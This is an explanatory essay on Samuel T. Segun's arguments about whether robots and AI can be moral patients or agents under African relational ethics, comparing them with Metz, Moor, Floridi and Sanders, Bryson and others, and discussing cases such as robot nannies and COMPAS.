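# Samuel T. Segun on the moral status of robots and AI in African thought

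## Moral agents, moral patients and Segun's writings on them

Samuel T. Segun is a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI and on African moral thought. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), Segun suggested that the kind of relationship-based ethics common in writing from sub-Saharan Africa could justify counting some robots as members of the moral community. They would count because people care for them and identify with them, whether or not they have inner lives.

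The suggestion is part of a wider debate about moral status. A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe duties directly to it. Hitting a neighbour's baby wrongs the baby, whereas smashing the neighbour's window wrongs the neighbour, not the window.

### Agents and patients

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if others owe it duties, whether or not it has duties itself. A moral agent is a being that can make moral decisions and be held responsible for them. Most adults are both. An infant is a patient but not an agent, since its parents must feed and protect it but nobody can reasonably blame it for biting.

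Moral agency and moral patiency raise separate disputes about machines. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, an empirical study that used AI-generated art, treats the dispute over responsibility as one about agency. In that dispute, some scholars think that a machine can cause harm for which nobody is properly responsible, and others reply that designers should take responsibility. Patiency concerns what people may and may not do to the machine. It has received less attention in the case of robots, according to *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, a study of how people perceive social robots. Writers who do discuss it often look for a property in the robot, such as emotion or consciousness, or a less demanding one, such as autonomy or the pursuit of goals. In 2024, Segun suggested starting instead from the robot's place in a relationship.

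### Segun's career and main texts

Segun is a Senior Researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town. Since completing a doctorate in computational and AI ethics at the University of Johannesburg, Segun has worked largely on policy, including a toolkit for a United Nations crime research institute on how police forces can use AI responsibly. Segun's earlier work includes philosophy of mind, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' publications, lists a 2019 chapter on neuroscience and the problem of consciousness.

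Segun's work on AI first treated African ethics as something to program into machines. In *Making Afro-ethics Computational* (2019), a conference talk from the doctoral years, Segun considered how a computer might follow a moral outlook common to the peoples of sub-Saharan Africa, which Segun called Afro-ethics. A programmer would choose an ethical system that suits a known method of programming, set it out in analytic form, then write the syntax and the utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) for an algorithm. Segun found Afro-ethics less structured than theories based on duties or consequences, and so harder to compute. The project treats the machine as a possible moral agent, and Segun's summary of the talk does not discuss whether anyone might owe the machine something.

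*From machine ethics to computational ethics* (2020), the first of three relevant publications, is also mainly about agency. In it, Segun divided the ethics of AI into fields that other writers tend to conflate. Robot ethics covers how people design, use and treat robots, including whether robots should have rights. Machine ethics covers how machines might make moral decisions and whether they could be moral agents. Computational ethics is the practical work of building and testing such machines. Segun also made robot rights depend partly on moral agency, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 suggestion.

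In 2021 Segun introduced a special issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. In the introduction, which PhilPeople lists under the title *Critically engaging the ethics of AI for a global audience*, he argued for a wider outlook in a field where Euro-American scholars had done much of the work. The issue's six articles covered machine agency, patiency and personhood, social robots, and explicability, the principle that people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results. In one of them, *Artificial intelligence and African conceptions of personhood*, Wareham (2021) argued that an African account of personhood that seems to exclude machines could include them.

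Segun's paper in *Data & Policy*, a Cambridge University Press journal, appeared online on 5 December 2024. It discusses how AI may harm two African values, Afro-communitarianism and human dignity. Segun argues that companies adopt AI for profit and treat ethics as an afterthought. Much of the paper describes cases, such as technology firms paying workers in poorer countries badly to label data, and recommendation systems leading young users to withdraw from other people. In another case, from October 2020, Facebook's automated moderation flagged images of police abuses in Nigeria as false and deleted them. Segun attributes this to an algorithm that Facebook had designed with the disinformation of the 2016 American election in mind.

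Segun discusses the moral status of machines in about one paragraph, at the end of the exposition of Afro-communitarianism and right before discussing how AI undermines that value. Segun does not mention the idea in the abstract or return to it in the conclusion, where Segun calls for AI that supports human beings and does not replace the contact through which they learn to relate to one another. The idea is best read as a consequence that Segun noticed in passing, and it lacks the detailed support that the paper's main argument receives.

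Segun's more recent work on AI safety has focused on other topics. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues 2025) does not address the moral status of machines, and cites the 2024 paper once, to support the point that AI systems should fit the values and needs of African communities. Segun did not address moral status in a June 2025 webinar talk either. EthicsLab's report of the event, *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), describes Segun discussing surveillance, biased systems and lost jobs, and mentions killer robots only as the kind of familiar worry that the organisers wanted to get away from.

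### What "African" covers

Segun uses "African ethics" and "Afro-ethics" interchangeably, in a narrow sense, for moral systems that reasonably represent the collectivist outlook of many sub-Saharan peoples, as described in English-language texts from West, Southern and East Africa. Segun chose these texts because they are among the most widely consulted, and left out works of Francophone origin.

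Segun does not hold that people of African descent share a single morality, either. At least as early as 2014, in an article on the prefix "African" in philosophy, Segun argued against treating one thinker's idea as the belief of a whole people, a habit called the myth of unanimity in the 2024 paper. Segun grants that other cultures value community too, and uses the label "African" for a distinct style, much as gridiron football is called "American" even though people play it in other countries.

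Segun is not always this cautious, and also writes that relationships have a pivotal role in *all* conceptions of African ethics, which a selection of English-language texts cannot establish. It seems safer to read the suggestion about robots as a claim about what one body of philosophical writing implies. Segun offers no evidence about what people in Lagos or Nairobi think of robots, and the argument does not need any.

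### Two African relational ethics

Afro-communitarianism is the view that communal relationships are central to morality. Segun distinguishes two answers to why they matter so much.

One answer, which Segun finds in Ifeanyi Menkiti, Yvonne Mokgoro, Augustine Shutte and Motsamai Molefe, is that a human being becomes a person through relationships. The philosopher Dismas Masolo, quoted in *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare*, holds that being a person is different from being a human being. Birth is enough to make someone a human being, but people achieve what philosophers call normative personhood by living well with others, and they can fail to achieve it.

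According to Segun, Menkiti argues that a person's humanity comes from dealings with other people, so without others there would be no ground for conferring personhood on anyone. Shutte concludes that our deepest obligation is to become more fully human by going further into community. On this version, an act is right if it promotes communal relations in so far as this helps the person acting to realise themselves, and wrong if it does not. Segun presents the psychopath as a hard case, since Menkiti's view would deny personhood to someone who lacks remorse and empathy.

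Segun prefers the other answer, that communal relations are good in themselves. Its main proponent is the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who commented on drafts of the 2020 and 2024 papers. In a passage Segun quotes, Metz calls an act right if it prizes other persons for their "natural capacity to relate harmoniously", and wrong otherwise, especially if it prizes discord.

For Metz, a communal relationship combines identity and solidarity. Identity means sharing a way of life with others and thinking of oneself and them as "we". Solidarity means caring about their good, which includes helping them and joining in their celebrations and mourning. The subject of a relationship identifies with others and shows them solidarity, while the object receives that identification and solidarity. Two friends are each both subject and object, whereas a newborn is at first mostly an object because its parents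 do nearly all of the identifying and caring.

Both ethics would have you go to a neighbour's funeral, but for different reasons. For Menkiti or Shutte, you should go because sharing in the grief of others is how you become a person. For Metz, you owe it to the bereaved, because they are beings who can share a life with you and going honours that capacity in them. Segun does not put it this way, but the contrast helps to explain why the question of robots comes up under Metz's version. A theory of whom to honour has to specify which beings qualify, and a theory of how to become a person has little direct bearing on that question.

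Segun gives three reasons for preferring Metz's version. First, scholars have done extensive work to refine it and apply it in bioethics, law and political philosophy. Second, it values relationships in their own right, while its rival treats them as a means to self-realisation. Third, it can ground individual rights, which Segun considers vital to the ethics of AI.

The first reason supports using the theory as a tool but leaves open whether it is true. The second nearly restates the theory and would persuade only a reader who already objects to valuing relationships as a means. The appeal to rights is the most substantial of the reasons, because critics often suspect that an ethics of community must sacrifice the individual, and on Metz's version each individual has a dignity that the community must respect. None of these reasons is an argument that Menkiti and Shutte are mistaken, and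 Segun continues to use their idea. The second of the two values that the 2024 paper defends is a human dignity grounded in normative personhood.

### The Kantian and utilitarian criteria

Segun compares both versions with two Western theories, which he says the paper takes as familiar and does not analyse in depth. In Kant's ethics, as Segun presents it, dignity depends on rationality and autonomy. An autonomous being can deliberate and hold itself to the moral law, without being driven by desire or merely obeying outside orders. Metz's theory is similar. Segun calls it deontological in form, meaning that it requires people to respect others as ends because of a capacity those others have. The theories differ in which capacity matters, which is reason for Kant and the ability to take part in communal relationships for Metz.

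The utilitarian criterion is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Utilitarians judge acts by their effect on welfare, so any being that can suffer counts, and in classical utilitarianism only sentient beings do. Segun adds that the concept of dignity is foreign to utilitarianism, and that utilitarianism and the African ethics he describes understand harm differently. For utilitarians, harm is pain or lost satisfaction. In the African ethics, an act also harms people when it damages their capacity to commune with others, as when a faulty facial-recognition match puts someone in jail and cuts them off from family and friends.

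Segun treats sentience as the utilitarian's test for moral status, but non-utilitarians can also hold that sentience confers moral status, a view philosophers call sentientism. For example, a sentientist can reject utilitarianism and hold that every sentient being has rights that no gain in total welfare could override. An objection to utilitarianism is therefore not necessarily an objection to sentientism, and any attempt to set questions of feeling aside has to take this into account.

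The criteria treat infants differently. An infant feels pain, so it easily meets the utilitarian criterion. It cannot yet reason about a moral law, so Kantians need a further step to include it, such as an appeal to the rational adult it will become. Segun takes a similar step for the relational view, describing a baby as limited in its capacity to commune but with the potential to do so. On Metz's terms, this appeal to potential looks unnecessary, because a baby in its mother's arms is already the object of a relationship. Segun writes elsewhere in the same paper that a being can have dignity without the mental capacity for reason, because it can be party to a relationship as its object.

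## Care robots and robot nannies as moral patients

Segun's argument about robots starts from Metz's distinction between the subject and the object of a communal relationship. Segun thinks that the role of object could provide "an Afro-ethical justification to widen the moral circle" to AI systems. His argument has four steps:

1. Any being that can be party to a communal relationship belongs to the moral community.
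2. A being can be party to such a relationship merely as its object.
3. People identify with some machines and show them solidarity.
4. Those machines therefore belong to the moral community, as moral patients.

Segun does not mention the machine's mind in any of the steps, and concludes that "questions about consciousness, rationality, and the like would not apply here". Segun asks whether a robot can be part of a relationship, whereas a Kantian would ask whether it can reason and a utilitarian whether it can feel.

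Segun counts robot nannies and care robots, which help to look after people who are ill or old, as moral patients, and "possibly" sex robots too. He thinks autonomous weapons and self-driving cars are unlikely to qualify, "especially given certain contexts", but doesn't say which contexts or why these machines differ from the others. Presumably, people rarely think of themselves and an autonomous weapon as "we". By the same reasoning, pets, totems and trees also qualify. Segun does not say what anyone would owe a robot nanny, or how its claims would weigh against a child's.

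Segun's wording is loose in places. He writes that an entity joins the community if it is "deserving of receiving some form of solidarity". But people can show solidarity to a thing that does not deserve it, and whether a robot deserves any is the point in dispute. He also concludes that what matters is the capacity of AI systems "to be subjects of a relationship". He probably meant "objects", since "subjects", read literally, would require the robot to care about people, which the rest of the passage does not require.

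### What Metz requires of an object

The second step comes from Metz, who set out the theory behind it in *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2011). Metz holds that a being's moral status depends on its capacity for communal relationships with normal human beings. A being that can be both subject and object of such a relationship has full moral status, and one that can only be an object has partial status. Metz thinks degrees of status explain common judgements about hard choices, such as the judgement that a bus driver who must hit either a mouse or a human adult should hit the mouse.

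Moral status also varies among beings that can only be objects, but only if people could bond much more easily with some than with others. If people who knew all the facts could bond much more easily with dogs than with mice, dogs would have a higher status than mice. Dogs would not have a higher status than cats if people could bond with dogs only slightly more easily.

Metz uses "capacity" to mean what the natures of both parties allow. A person who is asleep, or whom nobody has met, keeps full status because these obstacles are accidental. A rock cannot be the object of a communal relationship because nothing can make its life better or worse. Metz excludes knives and redwoods on similar grounds, since a tree can be a good specimen of its kind without having a good life. Segun therefore already goes beyond Metz's theory by including trees.

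Metz has kept this condition in later work. In a chapter of *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), edited by Tosam and Masitera, he denies moral status to shrubs and mosquitoes and reserves it for beings with, roughly, intentions and a quality of life. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), he denies moral status to any animal that lacks both, and wonders whether spiders and their relatives are an example.

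On this theory, a care robot with no welfare would have no more moral status than the rock, however fond of it its owner was. Metz requires that an object's life can go well or badly, and for a robot that probably depends on whether it can feel. Segun does not discuss this condition, though he is right that an object need not be rational, since mice are not. Metz commented on a draft of Segun's paper, but that does not show that he accepted this use of his theory.

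### Can people show solidarity to a thing with no good of its own?

Metz takes his theory to imply that only sentient beings have moral status. Coates (2025) argues in *Sentience, Communal Relations, and Moral Status* that this is a mistake.

Coates's argument relies on distinguishing two kinds of good. A being's welfare is how well its life goes for it, for instance whether it feels pleasure or pain. Its perfectionist good is how well it does as a member of its kind, which for a cheetah includes being fast and for a knife includes being sharp. Metz allows that solidarity can include concern for a being's perfectionist good, but only if the being also has welfare. He worries that otherwise knives and cancers would have moral status.

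Coates replies that the rest of Metz's theory already excludes things like knives and cancers, because a communal relationship requires both identity and solidarity. A collector may care about a knife for its own sake and work to keep it sharp, but no collector thinks of himself and the knife as "we". Normal people cannot feel solidarity with a cancer. Coates adds that writers on African environmental ethics often describe humans as living in community with plants and the rest of nature, and he sees no reason to think that all of these writers are confused about what community means.

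If Coates is right, Segun can keep his claim about trees, but his claim about robots is harder to defend. Coates excludes artefacts because people cannot identify with them, a claim about human psychology that may be false of machines with faces and voices. Wareham cites evidence that people often treat robots as companions and partners, and argues that on Metz's account it does not matter if the robot cannot reciprocate. However, the machines that Wareham would count as persons would also be subjects of relationships and genuinely care for others. Xu (2025), in *An Afro-Communitarian Relational Theory of AI'S Moral Status*, likewise ties an AI system's status to its capacity to be both subject and object of relationships. Segun's requirements for moral status are much weaker than Wareham's or Xu's.

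Even if a family thinks of its robot nanny as one of "us", the robot would still need a good that the family could care about. A tree grows towards the light whether or not anyone wants timber, so it makes some sense to speak of the tree's own good. A robot nanny does well when it keeps a child safe and amused, but that is a standard its users set. If the manufacturer reprogrammed it as a competent gardener, the family might be upset, but it is hard to say what the robot would have lost. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) report a related argument by Moosavi that machine learning does not bring AI closer to having "a good of one's own".

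People can maintain such a robot, grow fond of it and mourn it when it breaks. But this probably isn't solidarity in Metz's sense, which means acting to benefit others for their own sake. So the third step of Segun's argument is more convincing about identity than about solidarity.

People may also bond with a machine because of false beliefs about it. Metz holds that a being does not lose status when false beliefs keep people from bonding with it, and he compares animals by how people would respond to them if they knew the facts. By the same reasoning, bonds that rest on false beliefs should not give a being status. For example, a child who comforts a robot because it looks sad may wrongly believe that it feels sad.

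### Vital force and dignity

Later in the 2024 paper, Segun introduces vital force, a life energy that many African accounts ascribe to beings in different degrees. In the 2023 chapter, Metz describes a traditional ranking that rises from minerals through plants, animals and human beings to ancestors. Metz leaves vital force out of his own theory because he wants people to be able to accept the theory without contested metaphysics. Segun keeps it and gives it a partly psychological meaning, in which a life with vitality is creative, strong and growing, and one without it is weak, static or repetitive.

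Segun writes that "you cannot successfully commune with others if you lack vital force". If this requirement applies to the objects of communal relationships as well as the subjects, a robot without vital force cannot be party to one, and his argument for robot nannies fails. His argument avoids this problem if only subjects need vital force. The paper supports both readings. Segun says that dignity depends on vitality as well as the capacity to commune, but also that a being has dignity if it can be the subject or object of a communal relationship. By the second standard, a robot nanny would have dignity, which Segun does not claim.

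Separating moral status from dignity, as Metz does, could reconcile these passages. For Metz, a being that can only be the object of a relationship matters morally but has no dignity, and its urgent interests give way to those of beings with dignity. Segun does not draw this distinction himself, but he could say that a robot nanny enters the moral circle as the object of a relationship, and that dignity also requires vital force. This would explain his view that a human being who cannot reason still has dignity, since such a person has vital force, which the robot lacks.

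In a passage about AI systems that judge people, Segun also says that the systems' "sentience and capacity to commune is not yet as robust" as that of humans. This does not contradict what he says about objects, because a machine that judged people's capacity to relate would have to be a subject. But "not yet as robust" suggests that present systems have a little of both, and he gives no evidence for that. The remark also links communing with sentience, which he had earlier set aside.

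Segun's conclusion that AI should not replace the human contact through which people learn to relate to one another creates a more practical tension, because a robot nanny could easily replace it. The more a child turns to the robot for company, the more clearly the robot is the object of a relationship, so the machines with the best claim to moral status under Segun's argument are among those his conclusion gives people most reason to avoid. This is not strictly a contradiction, since a family that should never have bought the robot could still owe it something once it was part of the household.

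### Six cases

The table applies two tests to six cases: whether the being can be the object of a communal relationship, and whether it has vital force. Segun gives some of the answers, and the rest are inferences from his writing.

| Case | Object of a communal relationship? | Vital force? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot nanny | Yes (Segun) | Little or none (inferred) |
| Self-driving car | Unlikely (Segun) | Little or none (inferred) |
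| Dog | Yes (Segun) | Yes, but less than a human being (Segun) |
| Infant | Yes (inferred) | Yes (Segun) |
| Psychopath | Yes (inferred) | Yes, if every human being has it (inferred) |
| Companion chatbot | Yes, for some users (inferred) | Little or none (inferred) |

The robot nanny and the car differ only in how people respond to them. A manufacturer could narrow this gap by giving the car a name, a face and a soothing voice, but it would be strange if that changed what people owed the car. Such design could also imitate an infant. Metz thinks that people bond more readily with newborns than with foetuses partly because newborns cry, look people in the eye and have desires. Engineers can build a robot that cries and makes eye contact, but it is much less clear that they can give it desires.

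Segun treats the psychopath differently from the robot. Following Menkiti, he says that psychopaths lack the capacity to commune because they do not feel remorse or empathy. This is a reason to deny that they can be subjects, but they can still be objects of love and care, for example from their parents. Unless Segun applies the object test here too, he would admit a robot nanny to the moral community and exclude a human being who can suffer. Metz avoids this result by giving extreme psychopaths a lower status than other people but a higher one than animals, because people can sympathise and cooperate with psychopaths more easily than with animals. He notes that people readily feel for psychopaths when they learn that most of them suffered horrific abuse as children.

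Segun does not discuss companion chatbots, but there is evidence that some people form lasting emotional bonds with them. Pasandi and Pasandi write that Italian regulators banned Replika, a companion app, in 2023 after users reported emotional dependence and grief. A later Harvard Business School study found that the company had harmed users' mental health by changing the chatbot's personality. Some of these users may well have thought of themselves and the chatbot as "we".

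However, the harm in this evidence fell on the users. The company may have wronged them without wronging the chatbot, much as someone who smashes a window wrongs its owner. A robot nanny is also a single object in one house, whereas it is unclear whether a relationship with a chatbot would be with the character a user talks to, the app, or an underlying model that serves many users at once.

A body may also make people more inclined to include a machine. Pasandi and Pasandi cite an experiment by Ladak and colleagues in which 1,163 participants thought an AI system deserved more moral consideration if it had a body, helped others, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. A robot nanny could have all four features, whereas a chatbot has no body. The experiment measured people's beliefs about moral status, which are relevant to whether they will identify with a machine but do not establish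 whether they owe it anything.

### Actual relationships or the capacity for them

In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh also ground moral standing in relationships. They reject what they call the properties approach, in which one decides which property gives a being moral status, checks whether an entity has it, and treats the entity accordingly. They object that it is hard to know which property matters or whether a machine has it. In their view, people usually first respond to another being as someone who matters, then find properties to justify the response. They therefore hold that a robot's moral standing depends on its role in society and on how people interact with it.

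This is close to what Segun says about robot nannies, but further from Metz's view than the shared word "relational" suggests. For Metz, whether a being can commune with humans depends on its nature and on human nature, and is settled before anyone meets it. Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz’s African theory of moral status*, objects that this makes moral status depend on human beings, since a being that could not relate to them would have none. Applied to robots, the objection raises a worry about manipulation, because companies can study what makes people attached to a machine and build it in.

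*Dangerous liaisons* (2025), an article on AI systems made for social interaction, raises this worry about relational accounts in general. Companies design such systems to evoke moral responses, so people cannot assume that an apparent relationship is real. They need a further basis for distinguishing relationships that confer moral status from those that do not.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer the related charge that anything goes by saying that moral standing becomes a social fact, which no individual can change at will. They also accept that properties matter, but only as they appear to people within a relationship. The first reply limits what a single infatuated owner can decide, but it does not help if the same product misleads a whole society. The second reply gives that society no independent way to find out that it has been misled.

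Segun leaves it unclear whether a machine must be in a relationship or only be capable of one. He speaks of machines that "we exhibit solidarity towards", which suggests actual relationships, but in the next sentence he says that the object's capacity to be part of one is what matters. The difference matters for a robot that nobody cares about, such as a robot nanny that has never been used.

If only actual relationships count, the robot in the warehouse has no moral status. It would gain status when a child became attached to it and lose that status when the child grew up and forgot the robot. Metz rejects such a test because it would also exclude hermits, prisoners in solitary confinement and Robinson Crusoe. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could answer that meeting another being calls for a response, whether or not anyone cares for that being. This answer might protect a neglected robot in someone's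 house, but not one that nobody has met.

If the capacity to commune is enough for moral status, a robot in a warehouse has the same status as an identical one that a child loves, and a company that scraps unsold stock may be wronging thousands of moral patients. Metz adds that people have extra duties to those with whom they have communed, so a family might owe more to its own robot than to the one in the warehouse. These duties add to a being's moral status but do not create it.

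Both readings raise a problem for Segun. If he requires actual relationships, he can count the robot nanny as a moral patient and exclude the car without asking about their minds, but he cannot explain why Crusoe matters. If he requires only the capacity for relationships, he can include Crusoe, but he then has to say which machines have that capacity. Metz answers that a being must have a life that can go better or worse, which again raises the question of whether a robot can feel.

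## Self-driving cars, court risk scores and moral agency

In 2024 Segun thought that a self-driving car was unlikely to be a moral patient. In the 2020 article on machine ethics, he had used the self-driving car as an example of a machine well on the way to moral agency. He compared it with a desktop printer, which can have a moral impact when a whistleblower uses it to print secret documents, but takes no part in deciding what to print. A self-driving car does take part in moral decisions, and Segun thought this gave it a greater ethical burden.

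### Grades of ethical agent

Segun uses the philosopher James Moor's scale of four grades of ethical agent. The table lists Segun's examples alongside those in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Grade | What it involves | Segun's example | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intends them | Desktop printer | A watch that helps its owner to be on time |
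| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers have built in safety or security | Cash machine | An aircraft's collision warning |
| Explicit ethical agent | It uses ethical principles to work out what to do | Self-driving car, care robot | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | It also has features such as consciousness, intentions and free will | A human-like machine, which did not yet exist | A normal adult human |

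Segun classes self-driving cars as explicit ethical agents, whereas Moor wrote that even a sophisticated explicit ethical robot was still futuristic. An explicit agent in Moor's sense can find a reasonable resolution when ethical principles conflict. A car that brakes because its designers made it avoid pedestrians seems closer to the cash machine. Segun also later writes that "complex explicit ethical agents do not yet exist", which seems to conflict with his classification of cars unless they are simple explicit agents. He does not explain what would make an explicit agent complex.

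Segun supplements the scale with three criteria from Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). An agent is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside stimulus. It is adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it changes state. Segun thinks explicit agents are interactive and autonomous, and advances in deep learning will soon make them adaptable too.

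Whether something meets the criteria depends on how much detail one uses to describe it. For example, a spam filter that learns its user's preferences looks adaptable to the user, but a programmer who can read the code may see one fixed rule for updating the filter.

Segun holds that a machine with these features may be a moral agent "at least in a remote sense". Floridi and Sanders go further, arguing that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They apply the term to animals and organisations as well as software. On their account, an agent is morally good if all its actions stay within a set threshold, and evil if any action crosses it.

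This is a useful way to describe a machine that does good or harm, but it changes what "moral agent" means by leaving out accountability. A self-driving car could meet all three criteria even though it would make no sense to blame the car for a crash.

### Accountability

Segun wrote in 2020 that he knew of no artificial full ethical agents, meaning agents that make moral decisions and answer for them. He suggested that accountability was the major drawback of trying to build artificial moral agents, since artificial agents did not seem to answer for their decisions.

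AI agents have since become far more capable, and some now carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. Some of what Segun wrote about the state of the technology is therefore out of date, but the problem of accountability remains. An agent that acts alone for a day can do more damage than one that acts for a minute, and it is no better able to compensate anyone. *Almost Human*, an essay from the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun works, warns that treating such agents as human-like partners can reinforce harmful assumptions about responsibility.

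Moor's modest answer to the problem is that people can hold a robot causally responsible for what it did, then repair or reprogram it to do better. This approach is sensible, but people treat a faulty boiler the same way, and it doesn't settle who should apologise or pay.

Czyszczoń (2025), who reassesses Moor's grades in the light of European AI law, holds that moral assessment of the simplest machines, such as a watch or a piece of code, concerns the foreseeable consequences of their use. Designers and users are obliged to think about those consequences, and there seems to be no reason for that obligation to lapse when the machine is a car.

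### Electronic personhood

In the 2020 article, Segun also describes a debate about robot rights and writes that the case for them becomes more compelling as AI gets closer to full autonomy. He cites a magazine report that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee saw "electronic personhood" as a substantial basis for giving advanced AI some rights.

The European proposal was mainly about liability. In February 2017, the Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal never became law, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the people and organisations that supply and use AI systems. Legal personality would not have settled the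 moral question, because companies are legal persons too and few people think that anyone owes a company kindness for its own sake.

Segun presents the computer scientist Joanna Bryson as rejecting electronic personhood on the ground that robot rights let people hand off their responsibilities. Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) predates the European proposal by several years, but its argument still applies. By "slaves" Bryson means servants that people own. Bryson argues that because people design robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, legal and moral responsibility should work as it does for any other tool. An operator who misuses a robot is at fault, and the manufacturer may be at fault if the robot is badly made.

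One of Bryson's examples is an unstaffed railway station. It usually works well, and its ticket machines may offer more languages than a clerk could. But when an early Sunday train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. By replacing staff with machines, the company has lowered the standard of service people hold it responsible for. A blog post published by the Aspen Institute similarly objects that a plan to tax robots as persons would place responsibility on a party nobody could sue or punish.

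This is a strong objection to treating robots as moral agents, but a weaker one to treating them as moral patients. A dog's owner has duties to it but still has to pay when it bites someone. People could likewise have duties to a robot nanny while its manufacturer remained liable for every injury it caused.

Bryson's other main worry is more directly relevant to Segun's 2024 suggestion. People have limited time and attention for relationships, so they may give less to one another if they give some to robots. Bryson allows that robot companionship could sometimes be a net benefit, since isolated old people are healthier with a companion such as a dog. Still, Segun gives a similar warning against replacing human contact.

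### COMPAS and the capacity to relate

In the 2024 paper, Segun discusses COMPAS, software that influences moral decisions without making them alone by scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Segun argues that respecting a person's dignity involves recognising their capacity to commune with others, which other sentient beings who can commune are able to do. AI systems do not yet have enough sentience or capacity to commune. COMPAS therefore cannot determine whether a defendant is able to relate positively to others, and Segun concludes that courts cannot use it to make judgments or assess the risk of reoffending.

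COMPAS predicts whether someone will reoffend, and a system can predict this accurately without any grasp of the person's dignity. Segun's conclusion about risk therefore follows only with the added premise that a court may not rely on a prediction from a source that lacks this grasp. That premise is a substantial claim, and it would also restrict the use of simple statistics.

It is also unclear why anyone should have to detect the capacity, since Segun says elsewhere in the paper that every individual has it by nature. If so, a judge needs neither software nor sympathy to know that the defendant has dignity. The argument works better as an objection to how a score affects the judge, who may start to see the defendant as a record of past offences.

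Segun argues that undue emphasis on historical data can undermine forgiveness, reconciliation and restitution, and cut off a person's chance to recover their personhood. This argument does not depend on what machines can feel. It would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool, and it also applies to human judges who give too much weight to a criminal record. Segun also raises a simpler objection, citing research by the news organisation ProPublica which indicated that such tools wrongly rated people of African descent as more likely to reoffend.

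None of this shows that machines cannot be moral agents. Suppose a human clerk worked out the same score by hand from the same file, without meeting the defendant. The clerk would be no more able than COMPAS to recognise the defendant's capacity to relate to others, but would still be a moral agent. So a procedure can be unfit for sentencing even when a moral agent carries it out. Segun also writes "not yet", which suggests a limit of present systems that later ones might overcome.

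Moor accepts that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, but suggests that a database of needs and their behavioural signs could partly make up for this. He adds that competence would not always be enough, since a person could reasonably prefer to choose her next meal herself even if a robot were competent to choose it. A defendant might have a similar claim to a human judge, however good the software became.

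### Programming an African ethic

A machine that cannot yet recognise people's capacity to relate might still follow rules that protect that capacity. Segun aimed for this in his 2019 talk on Afro-ethics, which covered choosing an ethic and putting it in analytic form, but not the syntax or the utility function. Programmers can use three methods. In a top-down method, they give the machine principles to apply. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns from data, and a hybrid method combines the two.

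Segun's point that Afro-ethics lacks structure probably matters most for the utility function. Suppose a programmer gives a care robot points for the time relatives spend together. The robot could raise its score by pestering a reluctant daughter to visit every day, which would probably damage the relationship. A better formula might avoid this mistake. But the version of African ethics that Segun came to prefer requires people to honour each person's capacity to relate, which is more like a limit on how to treat individuals than a total to maximise. The programmer could write this limit as a list of forbidden acts, but would then have to define discord and ill will precisely enough for a computer. In the 2020 article, Segun raises the same difficulty about the phrase "least harm".

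In *Robots are not ethical like people*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Pretoria, Mabaso (2020) argues that designers can build ethical robots by using morally admirable people as models, and that this has advantages over starting from duties or consequences. If this method were applied to Afro-ethics, a robot might learn from people whom a community admires for how they treat others, without anyone first having to define good treatment.

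Mabaso also holds that computationally rational agents can be moral agents. Computational rationality means making the best decision available with limited information, time and computing power. Moral decisions are made under the same limits, so a machine that makes them well could count as an artificial moral agent. This claim is about functional ethics, and such a machine would not be a full moral agent like a human adult. Segun has some sympathy with the approach, and in 2020 he called rationality an important criterion for moral agency and wanted researchers to test machines for it.

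Even a robot that followed Afro-ethics perfectly would not be accountable under it. If a care robot wrongly kept an old man from his family, the family would want someone to admit the wrong and make amends. The manufacturer could do this, and the robot could be programmed to apologise. But the robot would lose nothing by apologising, and it is doubtful that a family could be reconciled with a machine that had never felt ill will or regret.

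### Do rights require agency?

Segun's 2020 and 2024 texts conflict over how agency affects what people owe robots. In 2020 Segun wrote that before anyone can ground robot rights, robots "first must be seen, to a degree, as moral agents". In 2024 Segun argued that a robot needs only to be the object of a communal relationship to enter the moral community. The 2020 article also says that consciousness might influence how people understand the agency and patiency of AI systems, and so lead to rights, but Segun sets consciousness aside in the 2024 argument.

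One way to reconcile them is to separate rights from moral consideration. Robots could matter morally as objects of relationships without having any agency, but would need some agency to have rights. The 2024 paper gives this some support, because Segun never says there that robots have rights, and he connects inalienable rights with a property that distinguishes humans from dogs and cats.

The difficulty is that in 2020 Segun defines the issue of rights as "the duties of humans toward robots". By that definition, anyone who calls a robot a moral patient is already saying that it has rights. Segun also writes in 2020 of rights that may conflict if people include AI systems in their moral circle, and in 2024 he proposes to widen that circle.

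Segun mentions the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into privileges, claims, powers and immunities. A claim is a right to have someone else do something or refrain from it, and an infant has claims to food and protection. A power is the ability to change people's legal or moral position, for example by selling a house, and exercising one does seem to require agency. Segun could therefore make a narrower and more promising distinction, that robots need some agency for powers but not for claims, but he lists all four kinds together without making it.

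Alternatively, "to a degree" may set a very low bar. Segun puts care robots in the explicit grade, so they could pass both tests. But the tests still give different results in other cases. The self-driving car has as much agency as the care robot on Moor's scale, yet Segun thinks it is unlikely to be a moral patient. Trees have no moral agency, yet he includes them. Segun could limit the agency requirement to robots, but he would then have to explain why robots must meet it and trees need not.

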